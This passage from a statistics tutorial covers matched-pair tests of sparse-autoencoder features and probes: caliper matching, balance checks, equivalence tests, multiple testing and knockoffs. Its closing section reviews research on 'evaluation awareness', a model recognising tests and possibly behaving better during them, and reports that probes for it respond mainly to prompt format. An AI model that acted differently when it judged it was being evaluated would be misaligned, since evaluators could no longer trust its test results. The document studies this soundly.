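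If formality and specificity raise the probability that a sentence is long by equal amounts, a formal but vague sentence has the same propensity score as an informal but specific one. The two would count as a perfect match for a control pair, even though f would differ greatly between them. This can't happen when formality is the only property on the list, because equal scores then imply equal formality.

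King and Nielsen also claim that tightening the caliper on the propensity score eventually makes the match worse, which they call the propensity score matching (PSM) paradox. Once the scores are well balanced, their remaining differences have little to do with the properties, so discarding the pairs whose scores differ most amounts to discarding pairs at random. This leaves smaller groups, which differ more by chance. In their simplest example, two groups each contain a man and a woman. If one person is deleted at random from each group, half the time the two people left are a man and a woman.

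They tested this on simulated data with two confounders and a true effect of 2. For each caliper, they fitted 512 regression models with different terms and took the largest estimate, to imitate a researcher who wants a large effect. As the propensity-score caliper narrowed, the largest estimate first moved closer to the true effect and then moved away again. With Mahalanobis matching, it kept getting closer. They also saw rising imbalance in two published datasets, on civic education in Kenya and on foreign aid, and similar patterns in most of the more than 20 unpublished datasets they checked.

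Wan replies that these results come from how King and Nielsen measured imbalance and bias. Their measure of imbalance averages absolute distances, so pairs with gaps of +1 and −1 count as two errors even though they cancel. Wan makes the same criticism of Ripollone, Huybrechts and colleagues (2018), who found a similar rise in imbalance in medical data in *Implications of the propensity score matching paradox in pharmacoepidemiology*, using other measures that ignore sign. Wan also argues that King and Nielsen's way of measuring bias, choosing the largest of 512 estimates, would produce bias even in a randomised trial.

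In Wan's simulations, with five confounders and 5,000 random datasets, the average signed imbalance in a confounder fell to about zero at a caliper of 0.2 and stayed there as the caliper narrowed by a further factor of 1,000. The unsigned distance between the group averages fell as the caliper narrowed to 0.2 and then rose, as King and Nielsen would predict. Estimates of the effect were nearly unbiased at calipers of 0.2 and below, even when the regression model left out some or all of the confounders.

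The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. The imbalances Wan describes cancel out across thousands of datasets, but a researcher has only one. Wan accepts that large chance imbalances become more likely as the sample shrinks. King and Nielsen don't dispute the theorem that propensity scores balance the properties on average. They also concede that other matching methods can show the same paradox, though only much later in the pruning. Neither side sees a reason to keep narrowing a propensity-score caliper once the groups are balanced.

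For feature tests, King and Nielsen's advice seems the better default. The list of properties is usually short and the researcher can often write more pairs, so there is little need to compress the list into one score. Signed differences within pairs are also much easier to interpret when each pair really matches. Propensity scores are more attractive for found text with dozens of recorded properties and thousands of available pairs, and even King and Nielsen consider them easier to justify when the matched sample is very large. Their warning about choosing among estimates applies to either method. Trying several calipers and reporting only the most striking result biases the test, so researchers should fix the caliper in advance or report the results for every caliper they tried.

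### Checking balance

The standard check is the standardised mean difference (SMD). For formality in a set of control pairs, it is

SMD = (mean A of longer members − mean A of shorter members) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of formality on the two sides. Wan gives the common rule of thumb that an absolute value up to 0.1 is acceptable. The researcher should compute the SMD for every recorded property, including those left off the matching list.

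The running example is borderline. With a caliper of 0.5, the average gap is 0.087. If the candidates are random pairs of sentences one unit apart in length, formality has a standard deviation of only 0.72 on each side of the surviving set, so the SMD is 0.12, which fails the rule. Dividing by the standard deviation in the whole corpus, which is 1, gives 0.087, which passes. The bias in f is the same either way, and with 300 pairs it is enough to mislead. The raw gap is more useful here than the pass-or-fail result because the researcher can compare it directly with the response they hope to detect.

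The signed SMD, unlike its absolute value, shows which way the remaining gap pushes the result. Suppose a feature is known to rise with formality and is also higher on the longer members of control pairs. If those longer members are slightly more formal, the difference in formality may explain the increase. If they are slightly less formal, formality cannot explain it, and the evidence that the feature responds to length is stronger than it looks.

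Unsigned measures show how well individual pairs match. In the running example, the average absolute gap within pairs is 0.25 at a caliper of 0.5. After the researcher balances the gaps in both directions, the signed average is near zero, but the absolute average is still 0.22. When the signed gap is small and the absolute gap is large, the two groups match on average but the individual pairs do not. Comparing histograms also helps, because two groups can have the same average formality but very different spreads.

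Good signed balance is hard to get by chance in a small set. If 100 pairs were matched only on average, as in a completely randomised experiment, the SMD of any given property would exceed 0.1 in absolute value about 48% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, this falls to about 3%.

### What the discarded pairs leave behind

A caliper also changes which sentences the result describes. In the running example, longer sentences are normally more formal, so the surviving control pairs are unusual. Their longer members are on average 0.36 standard deviations less formal than is typical for their length, and their shorter members are 0.36 more formal. The test mostly compares long, informal sentences with short, formal ones. This does no harm if the feature responds to length the same way in all sentences, as is true of f, which never responds to length. If the feature responds differently in ordinary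 long, formal sentences, the test may miss that. King and Nielsen accept discarding poorly matched units as long as the researcher says what population the estimate now describes.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) shows how severe the loss can be with text. The study used SAE features as the properties to match on, in a setting where the content of a text is the confounder. For instance, the topic of a news article may affect both which device people read it on and whether they share it, so anyone studying the device's effect on sharing has to compare articles with similar content.

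They trained an SAE with 128 features, 32 active per text, on embeddings of whole documents. To test the method, they used real documents with known topics and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on topic, with a true treatment effect of 2. They gave the method only the text, the treatment and the outcome. It binned each feature's activations, with cut-points at zero and at the median of the positive values, and then applied coarsened exact matching. A second version first selected features that predicted the treatment, adding more until, according to a statistical test, the remaining features no longer helped.

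The table shows the average error in the estimated effect over 100 simulations, with the share of treated texts kept after matching in brackets. The topic-model column shows results for an earlier method that matches on topics inferred from word counts.

| Topic that acts as confounder | No adjustment | Topic model | All SAE features | Selected SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (newsgroup posts) | 0.153 | 0.115 (2.2%) | 0.036 (0.29%) | 0.031 (15%) |
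| Religion (newsgroup posts) | 0.087 | 0.047 (2.4%) | 0.006 (0.40%) | 0.039 (82%) |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.104 (2.1%) | 0.021 (0.30%) | 0.027 (4.8%) |
| Five overlapping topics (EU laws) | 0.286 | 0.034 (21%) | 0.034 (0.25%) | 0.031 (0.42%) |

Matching on SAE features removed most of the bias in nearly every case, but matching on all 128 features discarded more than 99% of the treated texts. The simulated effect was the same for every text, so discarding them only made the estimate less precise. In a real study, where effects probably vary, an estimate from 0.3% of the texts might be a poor guide to the effect on the rest.

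Selecting features kept far more of the newsgroup posts but barely helped with the EU laws. In the religion case, it raised the error from 0.006 to 0.039. The SMD for religion after selection was around 0.2. Zhong and colleagues consider this reasonable because it was 0.55 before matching, but it is twice the usual limit.

The confidence intervals have the same problem as the 3,000 pairs in the running example. When the method matched on all SAE features, 91% to 95% of its intervals contained the true effect. With selected features, only 65% to 77% did for the newsgroup posts, at least partly because larger samples gave narrower intervals around estimates that were still biased. Zhong and colleagues also tried double machine learning, which models the treatment and the outcome statistically and doesn't discard unmatched texts. Its errors were often small too, but its intervals were so narrow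 that none contained the true effect.

None of this tests what an SAE feature encodes, and matching on all of an SAE's features to test one of them would be circular. The selection step could still help a researcher list properties to match. They could fit a similar classifier on the features of an SAE trained on a different model, have it predict which member of each pair is the formal one, and read the labels of the features it picks. Interpreting the labels would take some judgement. When religion was the confounder, the feature chosen in all 100 simulations was for Bible citations. When computers were the confounder, the frequently chosen features included ones for baseball and yeast infections, presumably because posts about those subjects are rarely about computers.

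## Analysing signed differences within pairs

After matching the pairs and checking their balance, the researcher has one signed difference, d, for each pair. The varied property, never the activations, determines the order of subtraction (more formal minus less formal, or longer minus shorter).

### Summarising the differences

For n pairs, the usual summaries are:

- the mean, d̄ = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n
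- the standardised mean, d̄/s, where s is the standard deviation of the differences
- the share of positive pairs, which is the number with d > 0 divided by n

The mean difference estimates the response directly when the members of each pair are one standard deviation apart. If the gaps vary, the researcher can divide the mean difference by the mean gap. Dividing each difference by its own gap is riskier, because pairs with tiny gaps contribute mostly noise.

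The standardised mean has no units, so it can be used to compare features whose activations have different scales. But it depends on the noise as well as the response. If the noise in the running example doubled, the standardised mean on target pairs would fall from 1.41 to 0.71, although the feature's response to formality would not change.

The table gives these summaries for f = A + noise, with pairs one standard deviation apart in the varied property. The right-hand column uses the caliper of 0.5 on formality.

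| Summary | Target pairs, exact match | Control pairs, exact match | Control pairs, caliper 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Standardised mean | 1.41 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Share positive | 92% | 50% | just under 55% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The mean absolute difference is misleading because noise alone makes it positive. If the differences are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, their absolute values average √(2/π)s, or about 0.8s. For f on exactly matched control pairs, this average is 0.56, and collecting more pairs doesn't bring it closer to zero. A feature consisting only of noise with a standard deviation of 1 would score 1.13 on any set of pairs. This is higher than f's score on target pairs, so ranking by mean absolute difference would place the noise feature above f.

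Taking the absolute value after averaging is less harmful, because the noise in an average shrinks as the number of pairs grows. But it still hides the direction of the difference.

### Three tests

Three tests are in common use, and all of them assume that the pairs are independent of one another.

The paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error,

t = d̄ / (s/√n),

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero. The differences should be roughly normal, or numerous enough for their average to be, but the activations themselves can have any distribution.

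The sign test counts the positive differences among the pairs with a nonzero difference, then computes the probability that a fair coin would give a count at least as lopsided. It uses only the signs of the differences, so it requires no assumptions about their sizes.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the nonzero differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Larger differences count for more, but the largest gets only the top rank, however extreme it is. The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a skewed distribution can also lead to rejection.

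When the differences are normal and the effect is small, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more pairs than the t-test, and the sign test about 57% more. When the differences are far from normal, the tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a feature falls by 0.1 on 70 target pairs and rises by 1 on the other 30, perhaps because it detects one formal phrase strongly and some informal habit weakly. The mean difference is 0.23, and the response is clearly positive by the t-test (t = 4.5), clearly negative by the sign test (p < 0.001), and not significant by the Wilcoxon test, because the positive and negative ranks have similar sums (2,565 and 2,485).

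Both tests are right, but the t-test suits a claim about the average response, while the sign test suits a claim about how often the feature rises. Plotting the differences would show the two groups.

None of the tests can distinguish a response to length from a matching error. At a caliper of 0.5, the leftover gap in formality makes f rise on just under 55% of control pairs. With 1,000 such pairs, the sign test would report a significant response to length about 84% of the time, and the t-test about 95% of the time.

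The researcher can correct for the leftover gap by fitting

d = b × (gap in length) + a × (gap in formality) + noise

to the control pairs. In the running example this removes the bias, and it costs almost nothing: with the 299 pairs that survived the caliper, the standard error of b is about 0.043, compared with 0.044 for the uncorrected mean. The correction does assume that the response to formality is linear and that the formality scores are accurate.

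### Features that are usually inactive

Most SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so many signed differences are exactly zero. In 1,000 target pairs, for example, a feature might be inactive on both members of 900, higher on the formal member in 70, and higher on the informal member in 30. The sign test drops the 900 ties. If the feature were equally likely to be higher on either member of the remaining 100 pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 13,000 times (p = 0.00008), so the test clearly rejects the null hypothesis.

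But the feature separates only a tenth of the pairs, and the difference has the wrong sign in 30 of those 100. Someone who used it to guess which member was formal, tossing a coin for each tie, would be right 52% of the time. "Positive in 70% of pairs" and "positive in 7% of pairs" both describe this result, depending on whether ties are included. It is therefore best to report the numbers of positive, negative and tied pairs.

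A feature that is usually inactive may still be a good formality feature within a narrow domain. For example, a feature that responds only to formal legal language will be inactive on both members of most pairs about other subjects. The researcher could test this by collecting new pairs from legal texts.

Dropping pairs where both members are inactive does not bias a test of direction, because the rule treats the two members alike. Selecting pairs by the activation of only one member does bias it. Suppose a researcher takes the 1% of sentences with the highest activations in the running example and finds a shorter, equally formal partner for each. The selected sentences had high activations partly by chance, so their noise averages 0.6, while their partners' noise averages 0. The activation is therefore 0.6 higher on average for the longer member, and f appears to respond to length. This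 mistake is easy to make because top-activating sentences are an obvious starting point for writing pairs.

### Showing that a feature does not respond

A claim that a feature encodes formality and not length needs evidence that length has little or no effect, and a non-significant test is weak evidence of this. Suppose 100 exactly matched control pairs for f give a mean difference of 0.1. The standard error is 0.071, so the result is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24. The data are therefore consistent with a response to length a fifth as strong as the response to formality. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers testing whether compression changes a model's accuracy, points out that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

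An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest response small enough to ignore, and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST):

1. Test the hypothesis that the mean difference is −m or lower.
2. Test the hypothesis that it is +m or higher.
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses the procedure to compare two kinds of probe across ten models. It sets the margin at 0.03, twice the tolerance used elsewhere in the study.

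Feature units are arbitrary, so the margin could be a fraction of the response on target pairs. In the running example, a margin of a fifth of the response to formality gives m = 0.2. The 90% interval for the 100 pairs above is −0.02 to 0.22, which includes zero but extends slightly past m, so those pairs show neither that f responds to length nor that it doesn't.

If the matching is exact and the true response is zero, about 110 pairs give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin of 0.2, and about 430 pairs give the same chance for a margin of 0.1. With the caliper of 0.5, the leftover bias of 0.087 takes up most of a 0.1 margin, so the researcher would need around 20,000 pairs. For a margin of 0.2, about 280 pairs would be enough.

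A difference can be statistically significant but negligible. With 1,000 pairs at this caliper, the t-test usually rejects a difference of zero, but the equivalence test almost always shows that the difference is smaller than 0.2. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would give an interval that excluded chance.

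That study did not fix a margin beforehand but reports the smallest one its data could support, which is about 0.22 for the 100 control pairs. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but every dataset supports some margin, even if it is a huge one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), on language models that grade text, therefore treats such margins as bounds on the effect and does not claim equivalence. In one of its comparisons, the estimate was −0.088 standard deviations and the 95% interval included zero, but the data ruled out only effects of 0.174 or more.

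It also reports the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. For 100 exactly matched control pairs, this is 0.2. A researcher with a rough estimate of the noise can calculate this minimum before collecting activations.

### Combining target and control pairs

For each set of pairs, the researcher concludes that the feature responds if the confidence interval lies entirely beyond the margin on one side, and that it does not respond if the interval lies entirely within the margins. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

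| Target pairs (A varies) | Control pairs (B varies) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Responds | Does not respond | Responds to A only |
| Does not respond | Responds | Responds to B only |
| Responds | Responds | Responds to both (entangled) |
| Does not respond | Does not respond | Responds to neither, on average |
| Undecided on either | | Collect more pairs or match more closely |

The verdicts should include the sign of each response. A feature that rises with formality and falls with length is entangled, and so is one that rises with both, but the two behave very differently. The sizes of the responses matter too, because a feature with a response of 1 to formality and 0.25 to length is much closer to a formality feature than one that responds equally to both.

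Concluding that the feature encodes neither property requires checking that it is ever active on these texts. All of the conclusions also assume that the texts in each pair match on every other relevant property, which cannot be verified from the differences alone.

### When the response to one property depends on the other

Averages can hide an interaction, where the effect of formality depends on length. A crossed design reveals it. Write f(formal, long) for the average activation on long formal sentences, and similarly for the other three cells. The interaction is the difference between the two target differences:

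[f(formal, long) − f(informal, long)] − [f(formal, short) − f(informal, short)].

Suppose a feature has activation 1 on sentences that are both formal and long, and 0 on all others. Its target difference is 1 for long sentences and 0 for short ones, and averages 0.5. The control differences also average 0.5. In the table, this feature would correctly be classed as entangled, but it would look the same as a feature that adds 0.5 for each property. The interaction distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

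*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives a worse case, a toy outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, yet together they determine it. Similarly, a feature that was active only on short formal sentences and long informal ones would have target differences of +1 and −1. Both the target and control differences would average zero, so the feature would appear in the table to respond to neither property.

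Signed differences in truth can cancel when a dataset includes both affirmative and negated statements. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used four statements about each city, affirming or denying that it is in the correct country or an incorrect one. Replacing the correct country with an incorrect one makes an affirmative statement false but a negated statement true. If a researcher pooled the pairs that differed only in the country, a feature that tracked truth perfectly would therefore have a mean signed difference of zero.

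Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average. In the running example, the interaction combines four noise terms and has a standard deviation of 1 per set of four sentences. The average of the two target differences has a standard deviation of 0.5, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many sets.

Some interactions come from the feature's scale. Suppose a feature's activation is the square of formality plus length, each coded as 0 or 1. Its target difference is 1 for short sentences and 3 for long ones, but taking the square root of the activation makes both differences 1. An interaction that reverses the sign of the difference is more robust, because no increasing transformation can remove it.

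### Pairs that share a template or source

Pairs built from the same sentence frame, or edited from the same review, tend to give similar differences. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. If every template contributes m pairs and the differences within a template have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

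For 1,000 pairs from ten templates with a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the pairs contain about as much information as 92 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each template and run the test on the averages. With ten templates, at least nine averages must have the same sign for the sign test to be significant (p = 0.02), since eight gives p = 0.11. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* similarly averages over repeated training runs before its t-test, so its sample is ten models.

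With more clusters, the researcher can use a clustered bootstrap. They draw whole templates at random with replacement, recompute the mean, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the mean varies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* resamples by item pair in this way for both its confidence intervals and its equivalence bounds.

Adding pairs to existing templates helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of pairs from ten templates would be worth only 100 independent pairs. Adding new templates is better and also tests the feature on a wider range of sentences.

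### Testing thousands of features

Many researchers test every feature in an SAE and report the ones that respond. With 32,768 features, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce about 1,640 false positives even if no feature responded to formality. The feature with 70 positive pairs and 30 negative ones is then weaker evidence than it first appeared, because if each feature had 100 nonzero pairs, two or three would show a split at least that uneven by chance.

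The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0000015 here. It controls the chance of even one false positive, but it makes sparse features hard to detect. With the sign test, a feature needs at least 21 nonzero pairs to pass, all in the same direction.

A less strict goal is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the target rate, and selects the features with the k smallest p-values. As Candès and colleagues explain, correlated tests can make the actual share of false positives vary a lot around its expected value. Features in one SAE are often correlated, so a researcher should confirm the selected features on fresh pairs where possible.

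Candès and colleagues developed a different method, called model-X knockoffs, to choose among many correlated variables that might predict an outcome. For SAEs, the variables are the features and the outcome is a label such as the sentiment of a text. The method has four steps:

1. Create a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
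2. Fit a model that predicts the label from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the importance of the real feature minus the importance of its knockoff.
4. Select features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which (1 + the number with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q.

W is also a signed difference, but between a feature and its fake copy. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false.

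*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. The study took the 512 features with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768 features. With q set at 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512.

His conclusion that the other 75% do not carry information about sentiment doesn't follow, because controlling the FDR limits how many features are falsely selected, not how many real ones are missed. His figures suggest that the method missed some. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, and features that carry no information should split evenly between positive and negative W, so at least 150 or so probably carry some.

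Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as signs of misleading features, but some negative values are expected by chance, and the method relies on them to set the threshold. The FDR guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. He approximated it with a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for activations that are often zero. One of his top three features was active on only 5% of inputs.

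Knockoffs do not replace control pairs in any case. They deal with correlations between features, while a matched-pair test deals with correlations between properties of the text. If positive reviews tended to be longer, a length feature could still help predict sentiment and be a correct selection by the method's own standard. Nor does controlling selection errors show what happens when someone intervenes on a selected feature, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

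### Signed differences on preference pairs

Preference datasets, which developers use to train language models to produce responses that people prefer, contain many ready-made pairs. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or a model has chosen as the better one. The two responses answer the same prompt, so their topics are largely the same, but they are not matched on length or style.

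In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to predict what a model would learn from such a dataset. One of their two methods scores a feature +1 on a pair if it is active only on the chosen response, −1 if it is active only on the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over clusters of related features. They also grouped the preference pairs by the features active on either response, so the grouping does not depend on which response people chose.

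For each group, Bhalla and colleagues compare the mean score with the mean outside the group instead of with zero. Chosen responses may be longer overall, which would make many features look favoured. Subtracting the outside mean removes this shared advantage. It would not remove a length difference specific to one group, such as if people preferred longer answers only to requests for advice. They also keep only results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This screens out noise but not confounding, because a confounded result would also replicate.

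They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset and measured how its responses changed. The predictions correlated strongly with the changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions from their other method, which starts from features of the prompt, correlated less strongly (R² = 0.58). This is good evidence that signed differences describe what a dataset teaches, but much weaker evidence about what each feature encodes. If the chosen responses are both longer and more formal, training will probably increase both, so a length feature mislabelled "formality" would still predict the change correctly.

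Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, represented each response as a list of numbers called an embedding, subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, and trained an SAE with 32 features on 27,734 such differences. Each activation is therefore already signed. A positive value might mean that response A is more specific, and a negative value that response B is.

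A language model described each feature from the five pairs with the largest absolute activations. Selecting pairs by absolute value is reasonable here because the aim is to find clear examples, and the sign still shows which response has more of the property. Another model then judged which response in each of 100 further pairs fitted the description better. For 18 of the 32 features, its answers agreed with the signs significantly more often than chance after a Bonferroni correction.

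To measure how a feature relates to preferences, Wedgwood and colleagues drop pairs where it is zero and fit

Pr(response 1 preferred) = σ(α + βD + γx),

where D is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, x is the standardised difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. They then calculate how much the predicted probability changes when D goes from 0 to 1. Dropping the zeros means that the result describes only pairs where the feature is active, as with the 100 nonzero pairs in the earlier example.

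The regression adjusts for length without matching on it, so it can use every active pair, but it assumes a particular form for the effect of length. It estimates whether the feature predicts preference beyond what word count predicts, whereas a control pair tests whether the feature responds to length. This difference matters in their data on academic advice from Reddit, where many of the features tracked both wordiness and formality. People there tended to prefer shorter, less formal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Without pairs that vary one property at a time, nobody can tell whether length or formality drove either preference.

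### Sums and differences of contrast pairs

The methods so far test features already chosen. A set of pairs can also help find a feature, and show whether the pairs differ in more than one way. Schouten and Bloem do this with contrast pairs, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". One member of each pair is true, but the method does not require labels that identify it.

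For each pair, they record the model's internal activity on the two members, x⁺ and x⁻, after subtracting the mean. The sum x⁺ + x⁻ keeps what the members share, and the difference x⁺ − x⁻ keeps what separates them. They look for directions along which the differences vary much more than the original activity does. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the positions of the two members along some direction. Then, adding over all pairs,

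Σ(p⁺ − p⁻)² − Σ[(p⁺)² + (p⁻)²] = −2Σp⁺p⁻.

The right-hand side is large when the two members of most pairs lie on opposite sides of the mean and far from it. Using sums instead of differences gives +2Σp⁺p⁻, which ranks the same directions in reverse order. Finding the directions is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that returns every direction with its eigenvalue as a score.

If the pairs isolate one property, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. It was for a set of Amazon reviews. In COPA, a dataset where the model must pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue tracked whether the answer described something pleasant. For example, the options for "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second direction predicted the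 correct answer with 70% accuracy. An earlier method that searches for a single direction had reached at most 68% in 30 attempts, and usually did little better than chance.

This check can reveal properties that nobody thought to rate, but only if the extra property varies at least partly independently of the intended one. If the formal member of every pair were longer in proportion to its extra formality, the two properties could produce a single shared direction and a single large eigenvalue. The pairs would then appear to isolate one property, and only control pairs could show otherwise. Squaring the differences also discards their signs, so the researcher needs some labelled examples to learn which end of a direction means "true".

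### Signed difference analysis in psychology

Psychologists use the name "signed difference analysis" for a method with a different purpose, which is to test theories about latent variables. These are quantities, such as memory strength, that nobody can measure directly, and they are closer to what this subject calls properties than to latent features. Dunn and James introduced the method in 2003, and *Signed difference analysis* (Dunn and Anderson, 2018) connected it to oriented matroids, a branch of mathematics that studies patterns of signs.

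A theory might say that several test scores depend on a few latent variables, without specifying the exact relationship. In symbols,

y = g(Mx),

where x lists the latent variables, M is a matrix that the theory specifies, and y lists the scores. The function g transforms each score separately. It is unknown, but it must be increasing (or decreasing) for every score.

An increasing function never changes which of two values is larger, so the theory predicts which combinations of signs can appear when a researcher subtracts one list of scores from another, whatever g is. Matroid Union's *Signed difference analysis*, a post by a mathematician who worked with Dunn, gives a simple example. If one ability determines the scores on every test, and Maria has more of it than Fred, she should not score below him on any test. If she scores higher on one test and lower on another, and measurement error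 cannot explain the result, the theory is wrong. Ties are compatible with the theory because some tests may be too insensitive to separate them.

Some theories rule out very few possible results. For example, one model of memory treats "remembering" a word and merely "knowing" that it appeared as stronger and weaker versions of the same signal. In an experiment with four measurements, the model rules out only the sign pattern (+, −, −, +) and its reverse. Earlier researchers had rejected such models after assuming a particular distribution for the signal, but without that assumption the model is very hard to refute.

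The analysis in psychology compares the signs of several measurements in a single comparison and does not require matching, whereas a matched-pair test examines one feature over many comparisons and needs matching to attribute the change to a particular property. The psychological method could answer a related question about two features. Suppose a researcher suspects that f and the length feature, B + noise, both follow the same underlying quantity. Moving from a long informal sentence to a short formal one would then have to raise both or lower both, but it would tend to raise f and lower the length feature. If that happened consistently over enough sentences to rule out noise, one quantity could not explain both features, even if each activation were an unknown increasing function of that quantity.

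## Two claims about language models tested with controlled inputs

In 2026, researchers used controlled inputs to test the claims that probes can detect when a language model is under evaluation and that some SAE features encode reasoning. The original evidence for both claims came from comparing two collections of text that differed in many ways.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make the results misleading. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To look for it inside a model, they often train a probe to distinguish benchmark prompts, which come from standard test sets, from prompts that people sent to a chatbot. These probes are very accurate, but the two kinds of prompt also differ in format. Many benchmark prompts are multiple-choice questions with lettered options, whereas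 users mostly type free-form requests.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such a probe responds to a prompt's context (evaluation or ordinary use, known as deployment) or to its format (benchmark-style or casual). Context is the target property A here, and format is the correlated property B. The study fills all four combinations:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
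|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts rewritten in benchmark format |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | User prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. It first sorted the user prompts by the benchmark they could plausibly fit, and Devbunova left out those that fit none. For a multiple-choice rewrite, its instructions were to include four options and leave out solutions and any mention of a test.

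The benchmark questions were also longer, with a median of 248 characters compared with 113 for the user prompts. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of user prompts from each bin, which left 1,076 examples on each side with similar lengths. This matches lengths between groups rather than within individual pairs, and it covers only the benchmark questions and the casual user prompts. The rewritten prompts are slightly longer, and the MuTual lines are shorter.

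Devbunova ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded its internal activity at the last token, and trained two kinds of linear probe. The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user prompts, and the "paired" probe on all four cells, labelled by context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

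| Probe | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A user prompt and its rewrite form a control pair because the request is the same and only the format differs. The standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewrites as evaluation but none of the casual prompts, so it responds strongly to format. Context changed the classification rate much less, by 4.3 percentage points among benchmark-style prompts and zero among casual ones. These percentages omit any change in the probe's score that doesn't cross the threshold, so the mean signed difference in score would be a better measure of a weak response to context.

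Because rewriting can change more than format, Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user prompts in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The standard probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so formality alone can't explain the jump to 94.5%. A general trace of machine-written text can't explain it either, since the same model wrote both sets.

In the first rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes supplied an answer along with the question, for instance by filling in an "Answer:" field. Devbunova calls this artefact "answer leakage". The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

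Leaked answers appeared in the rewritten deployment prompts but not in the real benchmark questions. Anyone comparing those two cells before the cleanup would have found a gap of about 29 to 44 points and might have concluded that the probe responds to context. Most of that gap came from the leaked answers, which also made the probe's response to format look weaker.

### What the second probe may have learned

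Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once training breaks the correlation between context and format. The paired probe's results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit a probe that learned to recognise datasets. Every deployment prompt originally came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The test prompts were a random 20% of the same datasets, so a probe that recognised each dataset would score just as well.

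The paired probe is likely to succeed whatever it learned, for a geometric reason. Suppose the model's activity on each cell forms a tight cluster. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions at each layer, so the centres of four clusters will almost never lie in a single plane. When they don't, a linear probe can separate any two clusters from the other two. It can group the cells by context or by format, but it can also group benchmark evaluation with casual deployment, which corresponds to no sensible property.

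That meaningless grouping would make a good control. If a probe learned the grouping as easily as it learned context, the paired probe's accuracy would be little evidence that the model represents context. The usual random-label control would not detect this problem, because it labels prompts individually and so breaks up the clusters.

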